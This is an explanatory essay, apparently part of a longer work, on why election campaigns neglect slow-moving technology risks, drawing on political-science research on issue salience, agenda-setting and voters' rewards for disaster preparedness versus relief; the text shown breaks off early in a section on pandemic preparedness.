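# Why electoral politics neglects slow-moving technology risks with no easy fix

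## How a problem becomes an election issue

A slow-moving technology risk is a danger from technology or industry that grows over years, has no fixed date and has no cheap or proven remedy. Climate change is the best-known case. Large majorities may tell pollsters they are worried about such a risk, even while candidates barely mention it and few people vote on it. Political scientists have mostly approached this puzzle through the wider question of how a handful of the thousands of problems a country has at any time become what elections and governments are about. Their starting point has changed little in forty years. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) begins from the fact that complex problems are plentiful while attention and resources are limited, so only some problems get onto a government's agenda.

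A slow-moving technology risk has several disadvantages in that competition. The timing of the harm is uncertain, so governments face no deadline, and waiting another year always seems acceptable. The harm is also spread thinly over many people. When a steel mill closes, several thousand people in one town know what they have lost and whom to blame, whereas a gas that slowly warms the planet does a little damage to nearly everyone, much of it to people who are still children. The remedy may be expensive, or may not yet exist in a form that engineers would vouch for, so candidates have little to promise. A government that spends on prevention also raises taxes or prices during its own term, while the benefit, a harm that doesn't happen, may come when its opponents are in office.

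Floods and epidemics share some of these features. Nobody knows when the next great flood will come, but engineers know how to build a levee. Natural disasters and pandemics are therefore useful comparisons, because when governments neglect a danger they know how to address, the lack of a remedy cannot explain the neglect.

### Salience and its two measures

People can worry about one issue, such as polluted groundwater, and still vote based on another, such as taxes. Political scientists use the term "salience" for the weight an issue carries when people vote. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, treats salience as relative because people have limited time, resources and mental bandwidth.

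Pollsters use two kinds of survey question to try to measure how important the public considers an issue. The older, known as the most-important-problem question, asks people to name the biggest problem facing the country, without giving them a list to choose from. The other names an issue and asks "How important is X to you?", usually with a scale from "not at all" to "extremely".

Ratings inflate low-priority issues because a respondent can call prices, schools, crime and toxic waste all "extremely important" without having to choose among them, as a voter with one ballot must. The interviewer has also just raised an issue the respondent may not have thought about for months, and calling a danger to the public unimportant sounds callous. There is old evidence that the ratings predict votes poorly. The American National Election Study added rating items in a 1979 pilot and in its 1980 survey,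 and *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) found no sign that people judging candidates gave extra weight to the issues they had rated as more important. This test does not measure the inflation itself, and scholars still argue about how much self-reported importance is worth; some now prefer to infer the weights from the choices people make. But it is a good reason not to read "70% say this is very important" as a forecast of votes.

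The open survey question that asks people to name the most important problem can miss issues they care about. Mueller (1996) called it something of a contest, in which respondents pick the most notable irritant from the calamities in the news. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the answers mix up two quantities: how important an issue is to a person, and how much of a problem it is at the moment, meaning how far present conditions are from what the person wants. An issue's "important problem" score is the product of the two, and the open question records only the issue with the highest score. An issue can therefore matter a great deal to people and never appear in their answers, because things are going well or because something else is going worse. Wlezien tested this on Gallup answers and found that between 1973 and 2000 mentions of the economy rose when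 the leading economic indicators fell. Rewording the question does not help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared it with a version that asks for the most important "issue" and got strikingly similar answers.

A danger whose worst harm lies ahead is, almost by definition, only a small problem today, so the open "most important problem" question will tend to understate concern about it. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports that few Americans named global warming or the environment in reply to the standard wording, but that a new version brought out more concern about both. Answers also scatter widely. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* found that inflation, the most common single answer in surveys between 2023 and 2025, was named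 by only 6.1 to 7.5% of respondents. If 1% name some technology risk, that is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. Still, the open question is a better guide than the rating to what will move votes next month, because it at least makes people choose.

### What the weights do to a vote

The standard model of voting, which goes back to the economist Anthony Downs in 1957, places voters and parties on a scale for each issue and assumes that people prefer the party closest to them. Wlezien uses a version with salience built in. Written as a loss, so that the voter picks the party with the smaller number, and with the distances squared, it is:

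Loss from party P = Σⱼ wⱼ (vⱼ − pⱼ)²

Here vⱼ is the voter's position on issue j, pⱼ is the party's position, and wⱼ is the weight the voter gives the issue. These weights measure salience and add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another.

Suppose a voter cares about the economy and some technology issue, each measured on a ten-point scale. Party A agrees with her completely on the economy but stands 7 points away on technology. Party B agrees with her on technology but stands 3 points away on the economy. Technology has weight w and the economy has weight 1 − w, and her loss on each issue is its weight times the squared distance. Her loss is therefore 49w from A and 9(1 − w) from B, so she prefers B only when w is greater than 9/58, or about 16%.

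The voter prefers A whenever she gives technology a weight below about 16%. At a weight of 5%, her loss is 2.45 from A and 8.55 from B, even though A is more than twice as far from her on technology as B is on the economy. Squaring the distances makes technology count for more, because it penalises a gap of 7 much more than a gap of 3. With unsquared distances, the threshold would be 30%.

The 16% threshold applies to a voter with only two issues. If she has others on which the parties are equally far from her, those cancel out, and she leaves A once technology's weight exceeds 9/49, or about 18%, of the economy's. A voter who gives the economy 30% would leave A once technology passed 5.5%. A party can therefore lose votes over an issue that is no one's top concern, but only if the parties differ on it. If A and B take the same position on technology, or say nothing that would let her tell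 them apart, the issue doesn't affect her choice, however much weight she gives it.

*Issue Voting* (Meier and Campbell, 1979) lists all the conditions that must hold before an issue can be said to have decided a vote. The candidates must take different positions on the issue. The voter must find it salient, have a position on it, and perceive the candidates' positions accurately. Her judgement of the candidates on the issue must match her intended vote and must have come first, since people often adopt the views of a party they already support. A slow-moving technology risk can fail to meet almost any of these conditions, and the candidates decide whether the first is met.

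### What parties choose to talk about

In the example, party B would gain from a campaign about technology even if it changed nobody's mind about technology, because it would raise w. Party A would gain from talking about the economy. This is the idea behind issue ownership, a party's lasting reputation for caring about an issue and handling it better than its rivals. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study*, Petrocik (1996) argued that campaigns matter mainly because they set the criteria by which voters choose, so candidates stress the issues on which they have an advantage over their opponents. On this view, rival campaigns spend much of their time trying to make the election about their own issues instead of answering each other. In many countries, one side now owns the issue of climate change.

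When voters don't trust one party more than the others on an issue, no party has a built-in advantage in raising it. A candidate who spends a week on the issue may make it matter more to every voter, but she can't be sure the attention will help her more than her opponent, and she has a week less for her strongest subjects. Building a reputation from nothing takes longer than one campaign. The first party to try has to do that work, and a rival can copy its position if it proves popular.

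An issue that splits a party's own supporters hurts the party, as the loss formula shows. Suppose half of them stand at 2 on the scale and half at 8. If the party stands at 5, everyone is 3 points away and the average squared distance is 9. If it moves to 2, it matches half of them exactly, but the other half is 6 points away and the average rises to 18. No position brings the average below 9, because the minimum is always the variance of the supporters' positions. Giving the issue more weight therefore makes supporters more dissatisfied with the party on average, so the party does better to change the subject. Many technology risks divide supporters this way because the industry that creates the danger also provides jobs. A labour party, for example, may include both a plant's workers and the people who live downwind.

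Political scientists distinguish position issues, on which people want different things, such as higher or lower taxes, from valence issues, on which everyone shares the goal, such as avoiding recession or corruption, and parties compete over who would deliver it. Petrocik and colleagues (2003) found in *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* that no party automatically owns performance issues, such as the state of the economy or the conduct of officials. These issues help whichever candidate can claim credit for good times or blame the other side for bad ones.

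A slow-moving technology risk begins as a valence issue, since nobody favours the harm. While the danger is still building, though, the government has no good results to claim credit for and the opposition has no disaster to blame on it. Once someone proposes a remedy, the risk becomes a position issue, because drivers, miners or shareholders would have to pay for it. Parties can compete over both kinds of issue, but the early stage gives them little to campaign on and the later one may divide their supporters.

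Campaigns' silence on a subject also affects the polls. Johns (2010) showed in *Measuring issue salience in British elections* that people who named one of the prominent issues of Britain's 2005 campaign as the most important were often not especially knowledgeable about it. They seem to have been reporting what the campaign was about. Strategists who conclude from such polls that voters do not care about a subject may partly be seeing the effect of their own decision not to campaign on it.

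### How governments ration attention

Officials, like voters, have limited attention. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones centre their account of agenda-setting, the process by which some problems get the attention of voters, media and government and others do not, on this limit. A government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to its own small community of specialists, civil servants and interested firms. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call this parallel processing. Congress and the president work serially, on one or a few prominent matters at a time. Most issues stay with the specialists most of the time, and policy on them changes in small steps. Sometimes a single interest dominates the community and sustains a simple, flattering public image of what it does. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy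 monopoly, and it dampens pressure for change.

Large policy changes come when an issue moves from specialists to the top level of politics. Baumgartner and Jones use crime as an example. In the late 1960s, as riots swept American cities, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of people naming it the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three trends then diverged, and crime went back to the specialists. Baumgartner and Jones could not tell which of the three had moved first. They compare policy change to a sandpile, where grains added slowly produce a few big landslides. A policy may likewise shift after a single blow or after minor events that have piled up for years. A slow-moving risk therefore has some chance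 of a breakthrough, but the theory cannot predict when.

John Kingdon, who studied the American federal government, described in his 1984 book three streams of policymaking that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, conditions compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, agencies and lobbyists work on proposals, often for years and often with some other problem in mind. The politics stream consists of the national mood, elections and changes of government. Major change needs a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political moment coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis add in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that windows need what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and resources in connecting their preferred solution to whatever problem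 is getting attention.

The demand for a ready solution most disadvantages slow-moving technology risks with no easy fix. In Kingdon's account, a proposal survives among specialists only if it looks technically feasible, fits their values, has a tolerable cost, and seems likely to win acceptance from the public and elected officials. Proposals to address a danger with no cheap or proven remedy fail on feasibility or cost before they reach politicians. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists, an implication they call partly counter-intuitive. If so, experts need to have a solution before the public becomes alarmed, because attention moves on too fast for anyone to start from scratch.

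Kingdon's scheme is easy to apply after the fact and hard to prove wrong, because any failure can be attributed to a missing stream. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves worry that the metaphor may be too flexible to identify causes. A fair test has to establish, from records of the time, whether a workable remedy was available before the problem drew attention.

### The rise and fall of attention

Anthony Downs, who had earlier written about voting, claimed in a 1972 essay on the environment that American domestic problems go through five stages of public attention that have little to do with how bad conditions are. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces the essay at length.

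In the pre-problem stage, the bad condition alarms some experts but not the public. Downs called the second stage "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic series of events, such as the riots of 1965 to 1967, makes people suddenly aware of the problem, and politicians under pressure to be optimistic assure them that the country can solve it soon. In the third stage, people slowly realise how much money solving it would take and how much large groups who benefit from the present arrangement would have to sacrifice. Downs's example was smog, much of which came from cars that millions of people went on buying. In the fourth stage, interest declines because some people lose heart, others find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then a different issue is usually entering its own second stage. In the final, post-problem stage, interest returns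 now and then. The problem still gets more attention than it did before the public discovered it, because the agencies and programmes set up during the excitement tend to survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the War on Poverty, was still running after poverty had stopped being front-page news.

Downs did not think every problem goes through this cycle. Those that do generally hurt a minority much more than the majority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves once the dramatic events are over. A slow-moving technology risk has the second trait and usually the third, but it may hurt hardly anyone yet, in which case it can stay in the pre-problem stage for decades. Downs also observed that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than afterwards, as with poverty and racism, whereas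 a danger that accumulates is likely to be worse at the end of the cycle than at the start.

The evidence for the cycle is decent on timing. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that government's organisational activity on an issue peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern, so a problem that draws attention when no plan is ready may get little action. Downs's account of what fading attention means needs a correction. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers about the country's biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had held up. This distinction between salience and opinion matters throughout the subject, and a party that mistakes a drop in salience for a change in opinion may repeal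 a law that its voters still want.

Downs left his "dramatic series of events" rather vague. The political scientist Thomas Birkland tried to define it more precisely with the idea of a focusing event, a visible harm that draws attention to a problem all at once. As *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition, the event must be sudden and relatively rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and concentrate that harm on a definable place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland called such events *potential* focusing events because many disasters make news without changing the agenda. In his *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the strongest example of an event that changed policy is the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska, which ended a fourteen-year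 deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Damage that people could not see, as after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, led to less policy change.

The Exxon Valdez case also fits Kingdon's account. Congress had been fighting over oil spill legislation for fourteen years, so it already had bills to pass. When the remedy is in dispute, an event may bring only attention. DeLeo and colleagues note, for example, that school shootings regularly capture the agenda but do not often change policy. They also cite research in which policy windows tended to open as experience of the problem accumulated, rather than after single events.

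A danger that builds up gradually fits the definition badly because it is neither sudden nor confined to one place. DeLeo and colleagues argue that officials learn about emerging diseases mostly through indicators, such as case counts, that accumulate over weeks or months, and a rising number rarely alarms everybody on the same day. Suddenness also matters because officials can present a disaster that nobody foresaw as bad luck, which makes it easier for them to act on it. If scientists have been warning about a danger for twenty years, the officials who take it up have to explain the delay.

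### Problems that never come up

These accounts all follow issues that gained political attention, whereas the political scientist Matthew Crenson started from issues that had not. In *The un-politics of air pollution*, Crenson (1971) asked why some American cities with filthy air had taken up the problem and others had ignored it. He mainly compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several large companies, passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949. Gary, which had been founded by its one large company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had fought regulation during most of those years. It hardly had to, because local leaders knew how much depended on the company, guessed how it would react, and did not raise the subject. Interviews with leaders in 51 cities also suggested that air pollution was less likely to become an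 issue where industry had a reputation for power.

His second explanation does not require a powerful company. Clean air benefits everyone a little, and politicians cannot give it to particular supporters as they can a contract or a new school. Those who rely on such favours have little reason to take it up.

A preference for wages over clean air does not easily explain Gary's silence, since East Chicago also lived by steel and got its ordinance thirteen years earlier. A more serious difficulty is that two towns differ in many ways. *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio* (Szymanski, 2025) compares two heavily industrialised states that were both anxious about their economies. Ohio had been a pioneer, but New Jersey built the stronger controls after the Second World War, which the study attributes to the institutions each state had inherited and how these shaped its bureaucratic politics.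 The weight of industry alone, then, does not determine how strongly a place controls pollution. Crenson's method is still the right one, because the only way to see the effect of an unspoken threat is to find a similar place without it.

### Four explanations to test

This work yields four explanations for why election campaigns neglect slow-moving technology risks. More than one may be true of the same case, but they predict that different things would end the neglect.

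1. Voters do not reward prevention. They may thank a government for relief, meaning spending after a disaster to repair the harm, and barely notice the levee that made relief unnecessary. If so, governments that invest in prevention should gain no votes by it, even where the remedy is known and cheap.

2. Parties avoid the issue. No party owns it, or it divides the supporters of those that might. Here the voters could be willing and never get a choice. Salience should then rise once one party takes a distinct position and campaigns on it, with no change in the danger itself.

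3. Attention needs an event and a ready solution. On this account long warnings do little, an accident with no workable remedy to hand brings a burst of alarm and then boredom, and action follows when the two coincide. It would count against this if governments had acted on a risk with neither.

4. Organised interests keep the issue quiet, by lobbying or, as in Gary, by being the kind of company that nobody wants to provoke. Places with similar dangers and weaker industries should then take the matter up sooner. This is the hardest of the four to establish, since where it works best it leaves the least evidence, and a campaign in which nobody mentions a danger looks the same whether someone has suppressed the subject or no one cared.

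## Disaster preparedness and whether voters reward it

The claim that voters do not reward prevention is easiest to test on natural disasters, because floods and hurricanes recur and the American government records its spending in each county before and after them. If voters do not reward politicians for building levees, they are even less likely to reward them for tackling a danger whose remedy is unproven.

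### Federal spending and presidential votes

Most of the debate goes back to Healy and Malhotra (2009). *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* compares federal disaster spending in American counties with the counties' votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separates spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control works and planning for hurricanes. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year to property and crops, and the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, preparedness spending fell from 28 cents in the three years before the 1988 election to one cent before the 2004 election, or five cents if one counts the grants to fire departments that followed the September 11 attacks.

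For each county, Healy and Malhotra took the spending per resident over the three years before an election, added a dollar so that zero spending would not break the formula, and took the logarithm. Leaving out two minor terms for earlier preparedness, their main estimate of the vote share of the president's party, in percentage points, is:

Vote share = 0.454 × relief − 0.136 × preparedness − 0.062 × damage + 0.938 × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

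The county effect accounts for anything constant about a county, such as a long Republican tradition or a hurricane-prone coast, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The other estimates therefore show whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when that county got more money than usual.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 points in the incumbent party's vote share. Doubling relief adds at most about 0.3 points, less than the half point reported in the press. By these figures, an extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. The estimate for preparedness spending is slightly negative and statistically no different from zero. Its margin of error rules out a coefficient above roughly 0.07, compared with 0.454 for relief, so any reward for preparedness was at most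 about a seventh as strong.

Healy and Malhotra then tested explanations for why preparedness spending won no votes. Projects begun and completed within a single term earned nothing either, which counts against the idea that voters credit the wrong president for works that take years to finish. Voters also didn't seem to remember only the final year, since relief had about the same effect whether it came in that year or at any time in the last three. Large preparedness projects did no better than small ones. Relief won votes when it went to individuals but not when it went to communities, for instance to clear debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so these data can't show whether people would reward preparedness that came as a personal benefit. When Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, they mean that voters are unwilling to pay for disasters in advance, not that they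 are forgetful.

### Where the $15 figure comes from

The study is best known for its estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15. To get it, Healy and Malhotra compared each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, allowing for past damage and relief. Counties that had spent 1% more on preparedness suffered about 0.105% less damage. Nationally, 1% of two cycles' preparedness spending was about $6.7 million, and 0.105% of the $47 billion of damage in an average cycle was $49.4 million, which gives savings of $7.37 per dollar within one four-year cycle.

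A levee keeps working after that. They assumed that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that flood works lose 6% of their value a year, so each cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds of the previous cycle's. Adding up these savings, with the first also discounted by one cycle, gives about $15 for each dollar spent. On these assumptions, spending an extra dollar per American in the 2000 cycle, $291 million in all, would have left the country about $4 billion better off.

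The figure is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The margin of error on the 0.105 estimate implies a range from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project on the list would probably save less. Their arithmetic treats the logarithm of spending plus a dollar as spending itself, which overstates the saving wherever a county received only a dollar or two per person. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* puts the experts' estimates at $4 to $15. Preparedness pays for itself several times over anywhere in that range, so it is still unclear why governments buy so little of it.

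### How far to trust the voting result

Healy and Malhotra found that a county received about 1.8% more disaster relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the last election. They controlled for that previous vote when estimating whether voters reward relief, and the result also held when they used a different method that matched similar counties. Still, if an administration sent relief to places where its support was already rising, some of the link between relief and votes would appear even if voters weren't rewarding the relief.

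The null result for preparedness has a different weakness, because the spending was probably too small to affect anyone's vote. Excluding firefighting grants, the federal government spent between 53 cents and $1.59 per person on preparedness in each three-year period. The study is therefore good evidence that presidents gained nothing from this spending, but it doesn't show how voters would respond to a large, conspicuous programme. One hint comes from Project Impact, a late-1990s scheme in which the federal disaster agency gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million to prepare with local businesses. The change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the chosen counties may have differed in other ways.

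Hurricane Katrina fits poorly with the finding that voters reward disaster relief. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after the 2005 storm, yet Republicans lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Most of the news coverage was about the botched rescue, and the money came later.

Healy and Malhotra were also responding to the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who had argued that voters punish governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks, which governments can't control. In Healy and Malhotra's data, the damage itself lost the president's party few or no votes. Gelman, Bullock and Sood have since argued in *Big if true* (2026) that the wider literature on voters swayed by irrelevant events is fragile. The relief finding doesn't depend on that literature, because relief is something a government does.

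### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, showed with a formal model that voters could favor disaster relief over prevention without being short-sighted. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, spells out the model's assumptions. Voters see what the government spends on prevention, whether a disaster happens and what relief follows. Unlike the politician, they do not know how likely the disaster was or whether he is corrupt. A corrupt politician can profit from prevention spending, so he will spend whether or not the public needs it.

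A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. A levee costs a town's taxpayers 10. Over its lifetime, it will save them 30 if the flood risk is high and 2 if the risk is low. One town in four has a high risk, and only a town's mayor knows its risk. Four mayors in five are honest, and the rest take kickbacks from builders. Each mayor serves one term and then faces an election, and the winner serves one last term.

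In the last term, no mayor has to worry about votes. An honest mayor builds only where the risk is high, so on average she is worth 0.25 × 20 = 5 to the town. A corrupt mayor always builds, and is worth 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 8 = −1. An unknown challenger has an 80% chance of being honest, and so is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. Voters should therefore keep their mayor only if they are more than 80% sure that she is honest.

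Suppose that mayors act in their first term just as they would in their last. Levees then go up in 40% of towns. Half of them are built by honest mayors, who build only in high-risk towns, and half by corrupt mayors, who build everywhere. A mayor who has built nothing is therefore certainly honest, while one who has built a levee is honest with a probability of only 50%. A challenger is honest with a probability of 80%, so voters should replace the mayor who built the levee, even though the average levee is a good investment. Five in eight levees are in high-risk towns, so a levee is worth 0.625 × 30 + 0.375 × 2 − 10 = 9.5 to the town that gets one. A flood before election day would not help the mayor much. Voters would learn that the town needed the levee, but a corrupt mayor would have built one there too, so the probability that she is honest would rise only to 80%, the same as the challenger's.

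Mayors can anticipate that voters will remove them for building a levee. An honest mayor who cares more about keeping her job than about gaining 20 for the town will leave the levee unbuilt even where the risk is high. Corrupt mayors face the same threat, and perhaps half of them don't build either. Only corrupt mayors then build levees. Voters vote out these builders, who are one in ten of all mayors, and re-elect the rest. Voters know that a quarter of towns need a levee and that hardly any of those will get one, but keeping a mayor who built nothing is still their best choice, since she is worth 4.3 on average, compared with 3.8 for a challenger.

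This matches what Gailmard and Patty found in a more general model. Fully rational voters re-elect politicians at very high rates even when they are certain that those politicians spend too little on prevention for the voters' own good, and they would punish any who spent more. Nobody in the example discounts the future, and the levee's benefit of 30 includes damage avoided long after the mayor has retired. Voters don't suspect relief spending because, after a flood, they can see the ruined houses and know whether the cheque arrived.

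Doubt about a politician's competence can do similar harm. In *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), another formal model, only some incumbents know more than voters about a threat, and voters may punish action that they later judge wasteful. A well-informed incumbent follows what she knows when voters look only at past results, but ignores it when they try to choose the better leader for the next term, which leads to worse policy.

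The evidence is mixed on whether voters in real elections think like this. In *Who Do You Trust?* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023), people played a game in which citizens could pay to prevent a disaster. Leaders knew what prevention would cost and were free to exaggerate it. According to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, citizens trusted leaders less and contributed less when the leaders stood to gain from overpayment. So people can follow this sort of reasoning when they know the rules.

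Hartmann tested a broader form of the idea in southern Malawi, which floods almost every year. In face-to-face interviews, people chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament who differed in how much effort they had put into prevention and relief and how well it had worked. They rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness. When they learned that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as successful relief, and those who repeatedly saw it work became more willing to reward it. Hartmann concluded that voters expect prevention to fail, but found no sign that corruption caused this pessimism. Ordinary doubt about the government's competence, such as whether it can build a sound dam, may be enough to explain it.

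### What people say when asked

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) directly challenge the idea that voters are short-sighted. They argue that earlier researchers inferred what voters want from election results without asking them. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, and registered their main hypotheses in advance. They weighted their samples to resemble the country but did not draw them at random.

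Respondents read definitions of disaster prevention and relief spending, with a warning that more of either might mean higher taxes, and then chose which the government should put first. Prevention was chosen by 69% and relief by 20%. A strong majority chose prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Respondents also read nine reasons to favour prevention and ten to favour relief, in varying order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had just read the case for it and 0.72 among those who had read the case for relief beforehand. The corresponding figures for putting relief first were 0.61 and 0.55. When asked about disaster spending before either idea had come up in the survey, 30% of people mentioned prevention in their own words and 33% mentioned relief. Support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6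 points between the two surveys as the COVID-19 pandemic receded, but respondents still put it ahead of relief.

They then asked people to judge an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief; in others the governor had declined to. Spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

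Finally, they looked at real votes and found twelve state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 devoted purely to disaster preparedness. Legislatures had put eleven of these to voters at a general election, and voters passed 82% of the eleven, against 75% of all measures that legislatures put on general election ballots over a similar period. With so few measures, though, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Legislatures also choose when to ask, often just after a disaster. In California, experts called the Central Valley's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, and the state put a $4.1 billion flood protection bond on the ballot in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina. The bond won 64% of the vote statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, which would get little of the money directly.

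Proposition 1E, as the bond was called, shows that such a mood can be useful but can pass quickly. Late in 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, Healy and Malhotra report, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but not enough to explain so large a drop. In a formal model of this pattern by Galanis et al. (2026), a disaster makes people overestimate the chance of another, which temporarily raises their demand for protection.

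### Two readings of the same answers

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, according to Gilens and colleagues. Federal spending from 1985 to 2010 favoured relief by about thirty to one, by Bechtel and Mannino's count. They also described a dam that would save about $20 million in flood damage, and randomly told respondents it would cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. More than 60% supported it. Bechtel and Mannino present their work as a study of why the public resists long-term investment. Gilens and colleagues interpret the same answers as showing that the public wants far more prevention than it gets, which is the more natural reading of a 48% share.

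Bechtel and Mannino found that living through a disaster had no consistent effect on people's willingness to invest, whether they measured exposure by people's own accounts or by local damage records. Patient people were more willing to invest, so short-sightedness plays some part. Information about what the dam would cost and how much damage it would prevent also changed people's answers, to a similar degree among Republicans and Democrats. For a slow-moving technology risk, it may be impossible to estimate either figure.

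The survey evidence also has weaknesses. Gilens and colleagues defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which assumes that the spending works. Respondents therefore did not have the doubt that Hartmann found in Malawi, or the one that Gailmard and Patty's model depends on. The 3.3 figure compares the general public's views of two policies, whereas Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief paid to individuals. Someone whose roof the government has just replaced may feel differently about relief than a national sample asked about it in the abstract.

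The imaginary governor also had only one thing on her record. Under the loss formula in the previous section, a voter's preference on an issue affects her vote only through the weight she gives the issue and what she knows about the candidates. Respondents all learned about the prevention spending from the survey and had only a past vote to weigh against it. A real president also runs on the economy, and most voters will never have heard of the flood works.

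Low awareness of preparedness spending is enough to reconcile the surveys with the election returns. Suppose one voter in twenty knows about the spending in her county and rewards it as strongly as voters on average reward relief. Healy and Malhotra's coefficient for preparedness would then be about 0.02, far too small to detect given their margin of error. Their data are compatible with up to about one voter in seven knowing about the spending and rewarding it this strongly. The result that presidents gained no votes from preparedness stands, but the inference that voters do not want it looks wrong. Ballot measures fit this account well, since they tell voters exactly what the money is for and let them vote on it separately.

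Politicians may also have misjudged the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) gave people figures on their state's spending and past disaster losses, and on average people wanted about six times as much spent on both preparedness and relief. State legislators believed that their constituents cared more about relief, and the 2035 Initiative brief on the study urges them to use the untapped support for preparedness to improve their chances of re-election. That advice may be premature, because Healy and Malhotra's evidence suggests that relief spending has won votes and preparedness spending has not. Legislators who followed it would need to make sure that voters knew about preparedness projects, such as levees, and believed they were needed.

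### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment in a real election. They would randomly assign precincts to three groups. Households in the first would receive a leaflet describing what the incumbent had spent on flood defences. Those in the second would receive the same leaflet with an independent engineer's finding that the works were necessary and fairly priced, and those in the third would receive nothing. If voters simply lack information, both leaflets should win the incumbent votes. If they suspect waste, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, the first leaflet should have no effect or even lose votes, and only the second should help. If they are short-sighted, neither leaflet should change their votes. The experiment would work best in a year without a recent flood, because a disaster makes voters briefly more far-sighted.

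A second experiment could show a random half of a state's legislators an accurate poll of their own districts and then follow all the legislators' budget votes and press releases. If mistaken beliefs are the obstacle, those who saw the poll should spend more on prevention and talk about it more. If nothing changes, the legislators probably doubt that the support in the poll would turn into votes. Gilens and colleagues report a similar experiment by Mullin and Hansen (2022), who told some randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to back repairs that would need a substantial tax increase.

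## Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

Hurricanes and floods hit one region at a time, and few voters hear what the government spends on preparing for them. COVID-19 reached every part of the United States during a presidential election year and eventually killed about 1.2 million Americans. It was the largest focusing event in living memory, and experts already had a list of remedies, so it is a hard test for any theory of why campaigns neglect prevention.

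### Campaigns before 2020

Before COVID-19, presidential candidates who mentioned disease were usually arguing about a failure that voters could already see. In October 2004, weeks before the election, the country ran short of flu vaccine. John Kerry, the Democratic challenger, told women at a meeting in Ohio that the shortage raised doubts about whether President Bush was ready for something worse, such as bioterrorism (Washington Times, 2004). The moderator of the third debate asked Bush about the shortage (govinfo, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Bush's campaign blamed Kerry for opposing a liability bill that it said would have helped vaccine production. It also pointed out that the administration had raised spending on flu preparedness from $39 million in 2001 to $283 million in 2004 (California Healthline, *Presidential Candidates Criticize Each Other on Issue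 of U.S. Flu Vaccine Shortage*). This increase came up in the campaign only as a defence against criticism of the shortage.

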